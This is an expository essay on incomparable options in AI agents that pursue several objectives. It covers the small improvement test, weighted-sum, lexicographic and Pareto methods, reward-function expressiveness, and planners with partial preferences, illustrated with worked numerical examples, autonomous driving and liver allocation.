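# Incomparable options in agents with several objectives, and how such agents fail

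## What it means for two options to be incomparable

Many decisions serve more than one aim. When a deceased donor's liver becomes available, a transplant service can offer it across the whole country, which gives the sickest patients a better chance, or keep it near the donor hospital, which shortens the journey and lowers the risk to the organ. A self-driving car has to drive safely and reach its destination. An agent weighing such aims usually finds one option better than the rest, and occasionally finds two equally good. Philosophers and economists have described a third case, in which neither of two options is better but they are not equally good.

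Incomparable options are a problem for any agent that optimises, meaning one that chooses by looking for the best result on its objectives. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents of this design cannot recognise when two options are incomparable, and that this causes several distinct problems in aligning them with human values. The argument requires that incomparable options exist and differ from ordinary ties, so it depends heavily on the definitions.

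### Preference, indifference and the gap between them

An *objective* is one dimension on which an agent scores its options, such as safety or speed. An agent *prefers* one option to another when it ranks that option higher after considering all its objectives together, and it is *indifferent* when it ranks the two equally. Two options are *incomparable* for an agent when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. An agent's preferences are *incomplete* if it has even one such pair, and *complete* otherwise. Standard decision theory assumes completeness as an axiom.

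An option *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so choosing between them requires no weighing of objectives. In an example from Tenenbaum's *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (2024), a football fan can take his child to the match in prime seats for a total of $30, or go alone and sit in the distant stands for $50. The first plan is better for saving money, spending time with the child and following the team. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no other available option dominates it. Most choices that need careful thought are between Pareto-optimal options, where a gain on one objective means a loss on another.

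Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Wang, like many philosophers, calls incomparable options "incommensurable". Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses that word for things that share no unit of measurement. Such things can still be easy to rank. For example, a lifetime's achievement is better than an apple pie, even though nobody can say by how many units. She reserves "incomparable" for options between which no positive relation holds. The definition above is weaker than hers because it rules out only preference and indifference, leaving open whether some other relation might hold.

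### Sartre's student and the small improvement test

In the standard example, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre in wartime France had to choose between leaving to join the Free French forces and staying at home to look after his elderly mother. In Wang's account, the student would have found neither option better even with well-informed estimates of how much he would contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be without him.

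That alone does not show that the options are incomparable, because a person who finds neither option better may simply be indifferent. Philosophers separate the two cases with the *small improvement test*:

1. The student prefers neither leaving nor staying.
2. Now improve one option slightly. Suppose he learns that he would contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought. He prefers this improved version of leaving to the original.
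3. He still does not prefer the improved version of leaving to staying.
4. Had he been indifferent at the start, leaving and staying would have been level, and anything better than leaving would also have been better than staying. Step 3 rules that out, so he was not indifferent.

He has no preference between the options (step 1) and is not indifferent between them (step 4), so they are incomparable for him. If they were tied, a small improvement to either one would make him prefer it, whereas incomparable options remain incomparable after such a change.

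Chang illustrates the test with desserts. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the diner still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. If the cream makes too small a difference to notice, Chang says, the cook can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie has definitely improved. The reasoning is older than Chang's name for it. She traces related premises to the statistician Leonard Savage, who used them in 1954 to tell preference from indifference in behaviour. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied the test in 1986 to a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

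A *hard choice*, in the technical sense, is a choice between incomparable options. Sartre's student and the diner both faced one, though only the student's decision was agonising. Wang's everyday example is choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Tossing a coin seems fine for choosing the holiday but rather unfitting for the student's decision. People *pick* when they select one of several incomparable options without coming to prefer it. They *resolve* the choice when they come to prefer one by deliberation, with no new information. Wang thinks that people can often resolve hard choices.

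### A numerical example

Suppose an agent scores four options on two objectives. An option's overall score is the weighted sum of its two scores, with weight *w* on the first objective and 1 − *w* on the second. The agent decides on behalf of a person, the *principal*, who considers any *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 an acceptable trade-off and has no reason to single out one value in that range. We call the values in this range the *permissible weights*.

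| Option | Scores on the two objectives | Overall at *w* = 0.4 | Overall at *w* = 0.5 | Overall at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| A+ | (8.5, 3) | 5.2 | 5.75 | 6.3 |
| B | (4, 7) | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| C | (9, 1) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The agent prefers one option to another when the first scores higher at every permissible weight. The overall score is linear in *w*, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

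B scores higher than A at a weight of 0.4 (5.8 against 5.0) but lower at 0.6 (5.2 against 6.0), so the agent prefers neither. It is not indifferent either, because the two options score equally only at 0.5. A+ Pareto-dominates A and scores higher than A at every weight, yet it still scores lower than B at 0.4 (5.2 against 5.8) and higher at 0.6 (6.3 against 5.2). A and B therefore pass the small improvement test, since improving A to A+ does not make the agent prefer it to B.

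If the principal accepts only the weight 0.5, A and B tie at 5.5, and the extra half point puts A+ ahead. With the full range of weights, the agent would prefer A to B only if A's first score rose above 10, and would prefer B only if that score fell below about 6.7. How much an option can improve and still be incomparable to the other therefore depends on how wide the range is. A principal with firmer views about the trade-off has fewer incomparable pairs.

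C is one point better than A on the first objective and two points worse on the second, so neither dominates the other. But A scores higher whether the first objective's weight is 0.4 (5.0 against 4.2) or 0.6 (6.0 against 5.8). C would overtake A only at a weight above two thirds, which the principal does not accept, so the agent prefers A to C. B and C are incomparable because B scores higher at 0.4 (5.8 against 4.2) and lower at 0.6 (5.2 against 5.8). A and C are therefore each incomparable with B even though A is better than C, which could not happen if incomparable options were tied.

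Incomparability is a relation between options, given an agent's preferences, though people often say that two *objectives*, such as liberty and equality, cannot be compared. In the example, A, B and C all trade the same two objectives against each other, and all three are Pareto-optimal if they are the only options, but only one of the three pairs has a clear winner. Wang describes two shoppers choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. One may be indifferent between the bundles and the other may find them incomparable, though apples and oranges differ in kind for both. He also describes a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody finds this choice hard, although both options are Pareto-optimal because each is better in some respect.

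### Unanimity among permissible orderings

The rule in the example is a simple version of a model from Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. The model uses permissible preference orderings, which are the rankings of options that a person may fittingly hold. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If permissible orderings rank the two differently, the options are "incommensurable", which means the same as "incomparable" as defined above. There are typically several permissible orderings because the relevant criteria have no fixed exchange rate, and each admissible way of weighing them yields one ordering. A weighted sum is the simplest way of weighing, but Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow the influence of one criterion to depend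 on how the options do on another. They note that people may also permissibly differ over how well an option does on a single criterion.

Hájek and Rabinowicz's main addition is that disagreement comes in degrees. If the permissible weights in the example all count equally, A ranks above B on half of the range and A+ ranks above B on about 65 per cent of it. An option scoring (9.8, 3) would rank above B on about 96 per cent, which would make it "almost better" than B in their terms, but still incomparable with it. The distinction matters because "almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz construct sequences in which each option is almost better than the one before, yet the last is worse than the first on every permissible ordering. They built the model for a puzzle about the value of large populations. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument,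 and the Pareto principle*, object that it avoids the unwelcome conclusion there only by accepting serious drawbacks. Their objection is to that use of the model, and the unanimity rule for comparing two options does not depend on it.

Economists reached the same structure by way of utility functions. In the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, completeness among them, chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single utility function. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory that drops completeness. The modern formulation, which *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) sets out, replaces the single function with a set of them. Write *x* ≿ *y* for "*x* is at least as good as *y*". A set *U* of functions represents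 the preferences when

*x* ≿ *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *U*.

When a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, two options are incomparable if one function in the set ranks the first option higher and another ranks the second higher. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok) proves that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, preferences that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness can always be represented this way.

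The technical conditions matter. Two years after publishing *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold when finitely many linear functions define the preferences. The numerical example meets this condition, because the weighted sums at 0.4 and 0.6 together determine every comparison.

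The philosophers' rule and the economists' rule differ when one option ties with another at one permissible weight and beats it at all the others. For example, an option scoring (10, 3) ties with B at weight 0.4 and beats it at every higher permissible weight. The agent prefers this option to B under the utility-set definition, but the two are incomparable under Hájek and Rabinowicz's definition, because one ordering ranks them as tied and the others do not. This case does not arise among the four options in the table.

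### What the disagreement between orderings amounts to

The model describes a pattern, and philosophers disagree about what lies behind it. They have three main accounts.

Chang holds that two things can compare in a fourth way besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. The sorbet and the pie, for example, are comparable in taste, though neither is tastier and they are not equally tasty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out her main argument that such things are comparable. It starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the more creative, and an imagined line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang says a small change along one dimension cannot make comparable things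 incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics have reasonably asked whether this argument is related to the paradox of the heap, in which a series of small steps that each look harmless leads to a false conclusion. Rabinowicz has a less demanding notion of parity, on which two items are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. By that standard, A and B in the example are on a par, and showing this does not require the line of sculptors.

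On the *vagueness* view, options appear incomparable because "better" has no sharp boundary. Broome (2022), in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability*, imagines many versions of the student's journey to Britain. Leaving is definitely better than staying if the trip is easy and his contribution is likely to be large, and staying is definitely better if the trip is very dangerous and likely to fail. For some versions in between, neither is definitely better, just as some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Broome treats a vague word as a package of sharp meanings, and a statement is definitely true when it is true on all of them. In the numerical example, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one sharp meaning of "better". On each of these meanings, A is better than B, worse than B or equal to it, so it is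 definitely true that one of the three relations holds, but it is indefinite which.

This undercuts the first step of the small improvement test. "Neither A nor B is better" is true only at the weight 0.5, so it is not definitely true, and the test no longer shows that all three ordinary relations fail. Broome once went further and argued, from what he called the collapsing principle, that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incomparability. He now accepts that a counterexample by the philosopher Luke Elson refutes the principle as a universal claim. He still finds it attractive, thinks it may well hold in common cases, and counts it as some evidence for his view, though not conclusive evidence. He says the same of a second consideration, that borderline cases shade into one another, whereas a zone of options that are definitely neither better nor worse looks like a gap in the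 scale. He grants that one could supply gradation there in other ways, with more assumptions, and Hájek and Rabinowicz's proportions of orderings look like one way to do it. They concede that a defender of vagueness can adopt their whole model and reinterpret each permissible ordering as a sharp meaning of "better", so the model cannot be used to decide between the two accounts.

The *epistemic* view is that one option is better, or the two are equal, and people cannot tell which. In the example, some weight in the range would be the correct one, say 0.45. B would then be better than both A (5.65 against 5.25) and A+ (5.65 against about 5.48), and a person who failed to see this would pass the small improvement test out of ignorance. Wang notes that this is a minority position and declines to argue against it, remarking only that the student's choice would stay hard even if he could predict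 every consequence exactly. That reply seems too quick, since a defender of the view can say that the student could predict the consequences and still not know the correct weights. Chang's answer is better. A diner has authority over what tastes better to her right now, so she cannot be missing a hidden fact, and her choice can still show the pattern. But this covers a limited class of choices, and applying it to wartime duties as well as desserts is an extrapolation, as Chang more or less admits.

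The philosophers Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl raise a separate objection, that comparatives in natural languages never leave two comparable things unranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply with an invented society in which ancestors "stand higher than" their descendants and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two strangers from different families would then be unranked, without any vagueness.

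How much of this we need to settle depends on the argument. An agent's preferences, and the gaps in them, can lead it to make a series of choices that leaves it worse off, or to choose differently in similar cases, whatever explains the gaps. The gaps remain if the explanation is parity or vagueness. On the epistemic view, an agent that believes it is uncertain about the correct weight can remove them by ranking all options using its best estimate, perhaps 0.5, which makes its preferences complete again.

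The claim that no single set of weights on human values is correct depends more on which account is right. It holds on the parity and vagueness accounts but fails on the epistemic one, which says a correct set exists but is hard to find. Wang's claim that AI agents cannot resolve hard choices may also be false, because it assumes that people can come to prefer an option without learning anything. Chang, who has also applied her account to AI design, thinks people do this by committing to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. If the epistemic view is right, people who deliberate successfully have instead discovered which option was already better. Elson argues in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that if incomparability is vagueness, we can learn very little about agency from it. He also argues that people who keep deliberating over a hard choice are often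 doing the same things they do in ordinary choices, such as checking that they have not made a serious mistake.

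## How an optimiser with several objectives picks, and whether it can recognise incomparability

The principal in the numerical example finds A and B incomparable, but an agent acting for that principal still has to do something when both are available. Designers mostly use one of three methods to turn scores on several objectives into an action. The agent can combine the scores into one number, take the objectives in order of priority, or discard the dominated options and leave the rest to a later step. The difficulty is that all three methods handle A and B without trouble and, in their usual form, give no sign that the principal had no preference between them.

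### Three methods on the same options

*Scalarisation* means combining the scores on all objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum, and choosing the option with the highest. The designer supplies the weights. If the designer picks 0.5, the middle of the permissible range, A and B tie at 5.5, and the agent takes either the first in the list or a random one, depending on the code. If A+ replaces A, it scores higher than B and the agent chooses it, although A+ and B are still incomparable for the principal. So A and B pass the small improvement test under the principal's own preferences but fail it under the weighted sum.

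A and B tie only when the weight is exactly 0.5. At 0.49, B beats A by 5.53 to 5.45, and at 0.51, A beats B by 5.55 to 5.47. Both weights are well inside the range the principal accepts. The designer therefore settles the choice between A and B by setting the weight, probably long before anyone knows that these two options will come up.

A weighted sum never contradicts the principal's preferences as long as the weight is permissible. The agent correctly prefers A to C and A+ to A, because both preferences hold at every permissible weight. The problem is that the weighted sum also gives the agent preferences that the principal does not have.

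A weighted sum can also rule out options that the principal would consider. Take a more balanced option D, with scores (5.5, 5). D is incomparable with both A and B, since it scores 5.2 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.3 at 0.6. But at every weight from 0 to 1, either A or B scores higher than D, so no weighted sum will select it. Whether this is a flaw is debatable, since something better than D is available at any given trade-off. A non-linear formula can select D. If the agent ranks options by the lower of their two scores, D gets 5, B gets 4 and A gets 3. But this formula still gives each option a single number, so it can't represent incomparability any better than a weighted sum can.

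*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* uses priorities instead of weights. The designer ranks the objectives and sets a threshold at which the first counts as satisfied. The agent compares options on the first objective, ignoring anything above the threshold, and moves to the second only if they are tied. This suits an agent that should first be safe enough and then perform as well as it can. With a threshold of 6, A and C qualify and B does not, so the agent picks A, which scores 3 on the second objective to C's 1. With a threshold of 4, all three qualify and the agent picks B, which scores 7 on the second. The agent never finds A and B tied, and the threshold determines which it prefers.

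A badly placed threshold can also make the agent contradict the principal, which a permissible weight cannot do. With a threshold of 8.7, only C qualifies, so the agent chooses C over A. A smaller defect is that with a threshold of 6, the agent is indifferent between A and A+ because it ignores the extra half point. A designer can fix this by comparing the uncapped scores as a last step.

The *Pareto filter* needs only the scores. It removes every option that some other option dominates. Given A, B and C, it removes nothing. C remains even though the principal prefers A to C, because the filter doesn't take into account which weights are permissible. The agent then needs another way to choose among the remaining options. If it chooses at random, it picks C a third of the time, and if it uses a weighted sum, it is using the first method again.

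If the agent treats two options as incomparable whenever both survive the Pareto filter, it will find incomparability wherever two objectives conflict. A and B pass the small improvement test on this reading, because A+ and B both survive too. But A and C also pass it. If C's first score rises from 9 to 9.2, both still survive, even though the principal prefers A before and after the change. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, no pair counts as incomparable.

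| Method | A or B | A+ or B | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's own preferences | incomparable | incomparable | A |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.5 | tie | A+ | A |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.45 | B | B | A |
| Lexicographic, threshold 6 | A | A+ | A |
| Lexicographic, threshold 4 | B | B | A |
| Pareto filter | keeps both | keeps both | keeps both |

No row below the first matches it.

### Cars and livers

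The planning module of a self-driving car makes this kind of choice many times a minute. As Wang describes standard practice, the planner considers candidate trajectories at each time step and selects the one with the lowest cost. The cost is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, staying in the centre of the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of the technical literature is about how sensitive the planner is to this tuning and which ranges of weights keep it reliable across driving conditions.

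Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist, and its first objective is progress and its second is distance from the cyclist. It can overtake now (option A) or wait for a wider stretch of road (option B). The car waits if the weight on progress is 0.49 and overtakes if it is 0.51. The planner's output doesn't show that the margin was 0.08 or that reasonable people would accept either weight. The engineers may never have considered this trade-off, since they were looking for weights that produced smooth and safe driving overall.

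Wang notes that nobody claims the weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk between road users. The car uses scalarisation because it has to choose an action. That seems right to me as a description of the engineering, but some have argued that the ethics of autonomous driving lies in how a car distributes small risks between people during ordinary trips, rather than in rare dilemmas about whom to hit.

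The liver-transplant case combines a Pareto filter with human selection. In Wang's account, Bertsimas and colleagues used historical US registry data to simulate hundreds of allocation policies under seven distribution schemes. For each policy they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how transplants were distributed across levels of severity. They could then show which policies were dominated by others, and they left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

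Each of those policies is itself a scalar rule. One of them ranks candidates by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once officials adopt it, allocating an individual liver is not a hard choice, because the size of the penalty already determines how urgency trades off against distance. Unlike in the car's case, somebody looked at the alternatives and knew they were making a value judgement.

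### The Identification Problem

Wang calls the failure to recognise incomparable options the *Identification Problem*. To identify a hard choice, in his sense, an agent must be able to distinguish incomparable options both from equally good ones and from pairs where it has a clear preference. His argument that current AI agents cannot do this runs roughly as follows:

1. For an AI agent, making a choice means outputting the best result given its options and objectives.
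2. There are two basic ways to do this with several objectives: scalarisation and Pareto optimisation.
3. Scalarisation requires a single reward or loss function over all the options. Such a function presupposes complete preferences, so no two options can be incomparable for an agent that uses one.
4. Two options can both be Pareto-optimal when the agent prefers one, when it is indifferent and when they are incomparable. Pareto optimality therefore cannot show which of these holds.
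5. No later step in the process draws the distinction either.
6. So agents designed as optimisers cannot identify incomparable options.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so an agent that reduces every option to a number must judge one option in each pair better or the two equal. Goodman (2021) had already made this argument about machine learning in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that supervised learning and reinforcement learning cannot represent options that are on a par in Chang's sense, because both depend on an objective function that outputs a single value. Wang's version is broader, since it also covers Pareto methods and does not assume that Chang's theory of parity is true.

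Premise 2 leaves out lexicographic ordering, but this matters little. A lexicographic agent also ranks every pair of options, even when no single formula could reproduce its ranking. Any complete ranking excludes incomparable options, and assigning each option a single number is just the most common way to produce one.

Premise 4 is true of the filter as engineers normally apply it, to the raw scores on each objective. Goodman overlooks this in his main example, in which the designers of a hiring algorithm have to choose a mathematical definition of fairness. He cites a survey that found more than twenty such definitions, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions on fair risk scores are in general incompatible. Goodman infers that choosing between definitions is a hard choice. But the proof only shows that each definition gives up something another one secures,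 which is also true of A and C. Goodman would need a further argument to show that no definition is better overall.

The remaining premise, premise 5, has the least support. It covers every step that could follow a Pareto filter, but Wang defends it mainly by describing how people use such filters now. A step that had the permissible weights could easily draw the distinction.

### What one reward function can express

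Researchers in reinforcement learning have also studied premise 3. In their field, an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each step, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward.

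Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor reject this. They work out what has to be true of somebody's goals for the hypothesis to hold. They treat goals as preferences over the courses of events that an agent might bring about, including gambles between them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) summarises their theorem: a Markov reward function (one that depends only on the current step and not on the earlier history) consistent with the preferences exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. These are:

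- **Completeness**, as defined earlier.
- **Transitivity**: if the first option is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Independence**: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity**: roughly, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
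- **Temporal γ-indifference**, a condition on how the agent discounts delayed outcomes, which lets the rewards from separate steps add up.

The theorem gives a necessary condition, so a single pair of incomparable options rules out a reward function that represents the preferences exactly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that writing a goal as a reward function excludes incomparability, and it urges designers to be aware of what they give up by doing so.

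Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive exact conditions for when a single reward of this kind can express a task with several objectives. Such a reward cannot express most of these tasks, most tasks in which the agent should be sensitive to risk, or most "modal" tasks, a class that they introduce. This result looks even more favourable to Wang than the previous one, but it concerns which tasks a reward can express, which is a different question.

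There can be tasks that no scalar reward can express even though their preferences are complete. Suppose an agent should make the lower of its two expected scores as high as possible. A is then worth 3 and B is worth 4. Tossing a fair coin between them gives expected scores of (6, 5), which is worth 5, more than either option. An agent that maximises expected reward could never value the coin toss above both A and B, because the expected reward of the toss is the average of theirs. The rule ranks every pair of options, so incomparability does not explain this failure. Incomparability is one reason why a reward function may fail to express a goal, but general results about expressiveness do not show that it is the reason in a given case.

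Representing preferences is also different from producing behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is only to behave in a particular way. For any fixed rule that maps each state to an action, the designer can give +1 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it. The demanding axioms apply only when goals are preferences.

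This affects how strongly one can state the Identification Problem. A designer could give the agent a third action besides taking A or taking B, reporting that the choice is hard, and reward it for taking that action exactly when the principal finds the options incomparable. The agent would then report incomparability correctly, even though it maximises a single reward and its own "preferences" over actions are complete. The designer must already know which pairs are incomparable, or have reliable examples to train the agent on, and that may be the harder part. But that is a lack of information, a different obstacle from the one in premise 3.

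### Planners that accept gaps in preferences

Wang writes that the concept of optimality itself conflicts with incomparability, which is a broader claim than one about current products. Robotics research allows a fairly direct test of this claim, because some planners take incomplete preferences as input.

*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) uses the example of Bob, who has a small robot bee to pollinate his tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips have the shortest lives, so he most wants the bee to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst outcome is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Two outcomes lie in between, and Bob finds them incomparable. In one, the bee pollinates two kinds but starts with daisies or orchids. In the other, it pollinates only the tulips. The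 bee has battery for 12 time steps, cannot pollinate in the rain, and has to stop and hide when a bird comes near, so it cannot be sure of the best outcome.

The planner works in five steps.

1. *Record the preferences.* It stores them as a graph with arrows pointing from worse outcomes to better ones. If no path of arrows connects two outcomes, they are incomparable. Two flights that end in the same outcome are equally good. The graph thus keeps indifference and incomparability apart from the start.
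2. *Track progress.* An automaton, which is a simple machine with a finite number of states, follows which flowers the bee has pollinated and in what order. The planner combines this with a *Markov decision process*, a model of the garden that gives the probability of each next situation after each action.
3. *Compare policies.* A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and in an uncertain garden each policy yields a probability for every outcome. For each outcome, the planner calculates the chance of getting that outcome or a better one. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on all of these chances and better on at least one.
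4. *Turn the chances into objectives.* For Bob, the objectives are the probability of the best outcome, the probability of the best or the two-kinds outcome, and the probability of the best or the tulips-only outcome. A fourth, the probability of getting some outcome or other, is always 1.
5. *Find Pareto-optimal policies on these objectives.* Rahmani and colleagues prove that every such policy is nondominated given Bob's preferences.

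In their test, Rahmani and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights on the objectives and computed the best policy for each. All 100 policies were nondominated, and they differed greatly. One gave a 24 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 74 per cent chance of pollinating only tulips. Another gave up the best outcome for a probability of 1.00 of pollinating two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. Rahmani and colleagues offer no rule for choosing between the policies.

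This differs from the ordinary Pareto filter in its objectives. The planner builds them from Bob's preferences, rather than from raw quantities such as time or the number of flowers, so that they conflict only where his preferences leave a conflict unresolved. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), a longer version of the work, supports this by citing the theorem that a set of utility functions can represent any partial order on a finite set, which is how economists represent incomplete preferences.

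The same move works in the numerical example. Instead of the raw scores, give the filter each option's overall score at the two ends of the permissible range:

| Option | Raw scores | Overall at 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 3) | (5.0, 6.0) |
| A+ | (8.5, 3) | (5.2, 6.3) |
| B | (4, 7) | (5.8, 5.2) |
| C | (9, 1) | (4.2, 5.8) |

A now dominates C, so the filter removes C. It keeps both A and B, and also both A+ and B, so the pair passes the small improvement test. Two options would be equally good only if their overall scores were identical. The filter now reproduces all the principal's preferences and the gaps in them. Premise 4 of Wang's argument therefore holds for a filter on raw objectives but not for this one. His proposed remedy, an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, depends on much the same fact.

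I do not think Wang can dismiss such planners by replying that Bob told the planner which outcomes are incomparable, so it did not identify anything. A scalarising agent prefers A to C only because a designer gave it weights, and nobody concludes from this that it cannot tell which of the two is better. Bob also told the planner only about outcomes, and it works out from this which policies are incomparable.

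A better reply is that the agent in the garden is still an ordinary optimiser. Each of the 100 policies came from maximising a weighted sum, and somebody has to pick one before the bee can fly. The planning software can recognise that policies are incomparable, but once the bee takes off, it has no record that another policy was just as acceptable, unless the designer keeps the set of policies and uses it.

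Rahmani and colleagues give two reasons why preferences might be incomplete: the options may be truly incomparable, or the agent may have lost contact with its server and have only part of the user's preferences. The planner's graph represents both in the same way. An agent that uses it can distinguish a missing preference from a tie, but cannot tell whether the user finds the options incomparable or has a preference that the agent doesn't know.

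Technical choices can also close or open gaps. The 2024 version compares three ways of extending an order on outcomes to an order on policies. One of its examples has the same structure as Bob's preferences, so it carries over to the garden. Consider two policies:

| Outcome | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 30% |
| Two kinds, not tulips first | 50% | 20% |
| Tulips only | 30% | 0% |
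| Worst | 20% | 50% |

The "weak" order, used in step 3, compares policies by their chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. It ranks the second policy higher because that policy has some chance of the best result and the two are equal on the other objectives. The "weak\*" order compares policies by their chance of avoiding each outcome and everything below it. It ranks the first policy higher because that policy is less likely to end in the worst result. The "strong" order uses both comparisons, and the policies are incomparable under it. Bob's preferences over outcomes are the same in all three cases. A designer who adopts one of the weaker orders for convenience has therefore decided whether a chance of the best result is worth a higher risk of the worst, much as an engineer does by setting a weight.

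*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) avoids weights altogether. Its planner tracks the best outcomes the agent can currently guarantee. A move is an *improvement* if it replaces one of these with something better and a *weakening* if it replaces one with something worse, and a single move can be both. The planner looks for strategies that never weaken the agent's position and that improve it, either with positive probability or with certainty.

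Their example of why this needs care is an agent with two actions. The first guarantees a modest goal. The second guarantees one of two better goals, which are incomparable with each other, but chance decides which. The second action is plainly better, but an agent that considers one guaranteed goal at a time takes the first, because it cannot guarantee either of the better goals individually. An agent can still act sensibly when it cannot rank two options, provided its design allows for such pairs.

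Wang is right about the designs that engineers mostly use, including the driving planner, but wrong about optimisation in general, because an optimiser can choose a nondominated option even when its preferences are incomplete. He partly accepts this, since he considers the Identification Problem potentially solvable and sketches a solution built from optimisers. In robotics, people have already built such a solution for small problems with explicit preferences. The model of Bob's garden had about 10,000 states before the planner added the automaton and about 37,000 afterwards, far fewer than a model of a city street would need.

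### Whether a language model chooses at all

Large language models are an awkward case for this argument. If someone asks one whether to go to Lisbon or Barcelona, it will discuss prices and architecture, and it may well say that the choice is hard. Wang acknowledges this and criticises Goodman and Chang for not dealing with it, though he notes that Goodman published before ChatGPT came out. He argues that a language model giving such advice predicts text one token at a time, and in doing so plays the role of somebody deciding without making a choice itself. In his view, it does not weigh the person's objectives, and enjoying the seafood and saving money are not objectives of its own. He thinks this holds even for the most agentic models, since they work in the same way underneath, so he builds his case on cars and organ allocation.

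This is reasonable for a model that only gives advice, because the traveller decides and the model's text is one of the things she considers. But many agents now run on language models and act through tools. If a travel agent of this kind can make payments and books the flight to Lisbon, the agent alone has chosen the traveller's destination.

Wang's criteria do not clearly exclude this agent without also excluding the car. A driving planner does not care about arriving on time either. In an appendix, Wang says that a driving algorithm that always protects pedestrians is not responding to reasons, because no known AI has intentionality, yet he still treats such systems as decision-makers. So not caring about the outcome cannot disqualify a language model.

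The more relevant difference is in the mechanism. The car's planner searches over defined trajectories with an explicit cost function, and nobody can point to a comparable function inside a language model that ranks Lisbon and Barcelona. This is a good reason to think that the argument from optimisation does not apply to the model, but not that the model made no choice. The agent still selected one option and acted on it, which is what matters to somebody who has delegated a decision.

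If we accept tool-using agents as choosers, Wang's conclusion could still be true of them, but it needs different support. He argues that even then, no study has shown that language models can identify incomparable options. Studies that borrow methods from economics assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they could not detect incomparability. Studies of dilemmas look at conflicts between values or principles, and detecting such a conflict takes no more than a Pareto filter. These criticisms are fair, but they leave open whether language models can identify incomparability, whereas his argument about scalarising agents is close to a proof.

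He also argues that training settles the trade-offs in advance. Developers train language models on scalar reward or loss functions that balance several aims, such as accuracy and good conduct. But a model trained on a scalar reward need not end up with complete preferences. The +1 and −1 construction shows that such a reward can produce any fixed pattern of behaviour, including reporting that A and B are incomparable and that A+ and B are too. How a trained model actually treats such pairs has to be tested.

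A tool-using agent can also avoid the issue by calculating. If the principal states the permissible range of weights, the agent can run a few lines of code that score each option at 0.4 and at 0.6, and report which pairs change order. Next-token prediction does not prevent this. Someone who thinks that recognising a hard choice requires understanding why it is hard would not accept this as recognition, but it would give the principal the information that a weighted sum leaves out. Most principals have never stated a range, however, so the agent would still need to get one from somewhere.

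## Stalling, defaulting and the lack of correct weights

An agent that has the permissible weights can work out that A and B are incomparable, but it still needs a rule for what to do then. One such rule is to keep what it already has unless a change is clearly an improvement, which may make the agent stall for a long time. Designers face a different problem much earlier, when they look for the correct weights to give an agent and there are none. The two problems are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. An agent can stall even though its designers represented the principal's preferences perfectly, and an agent with arbitrary weights may never stall.

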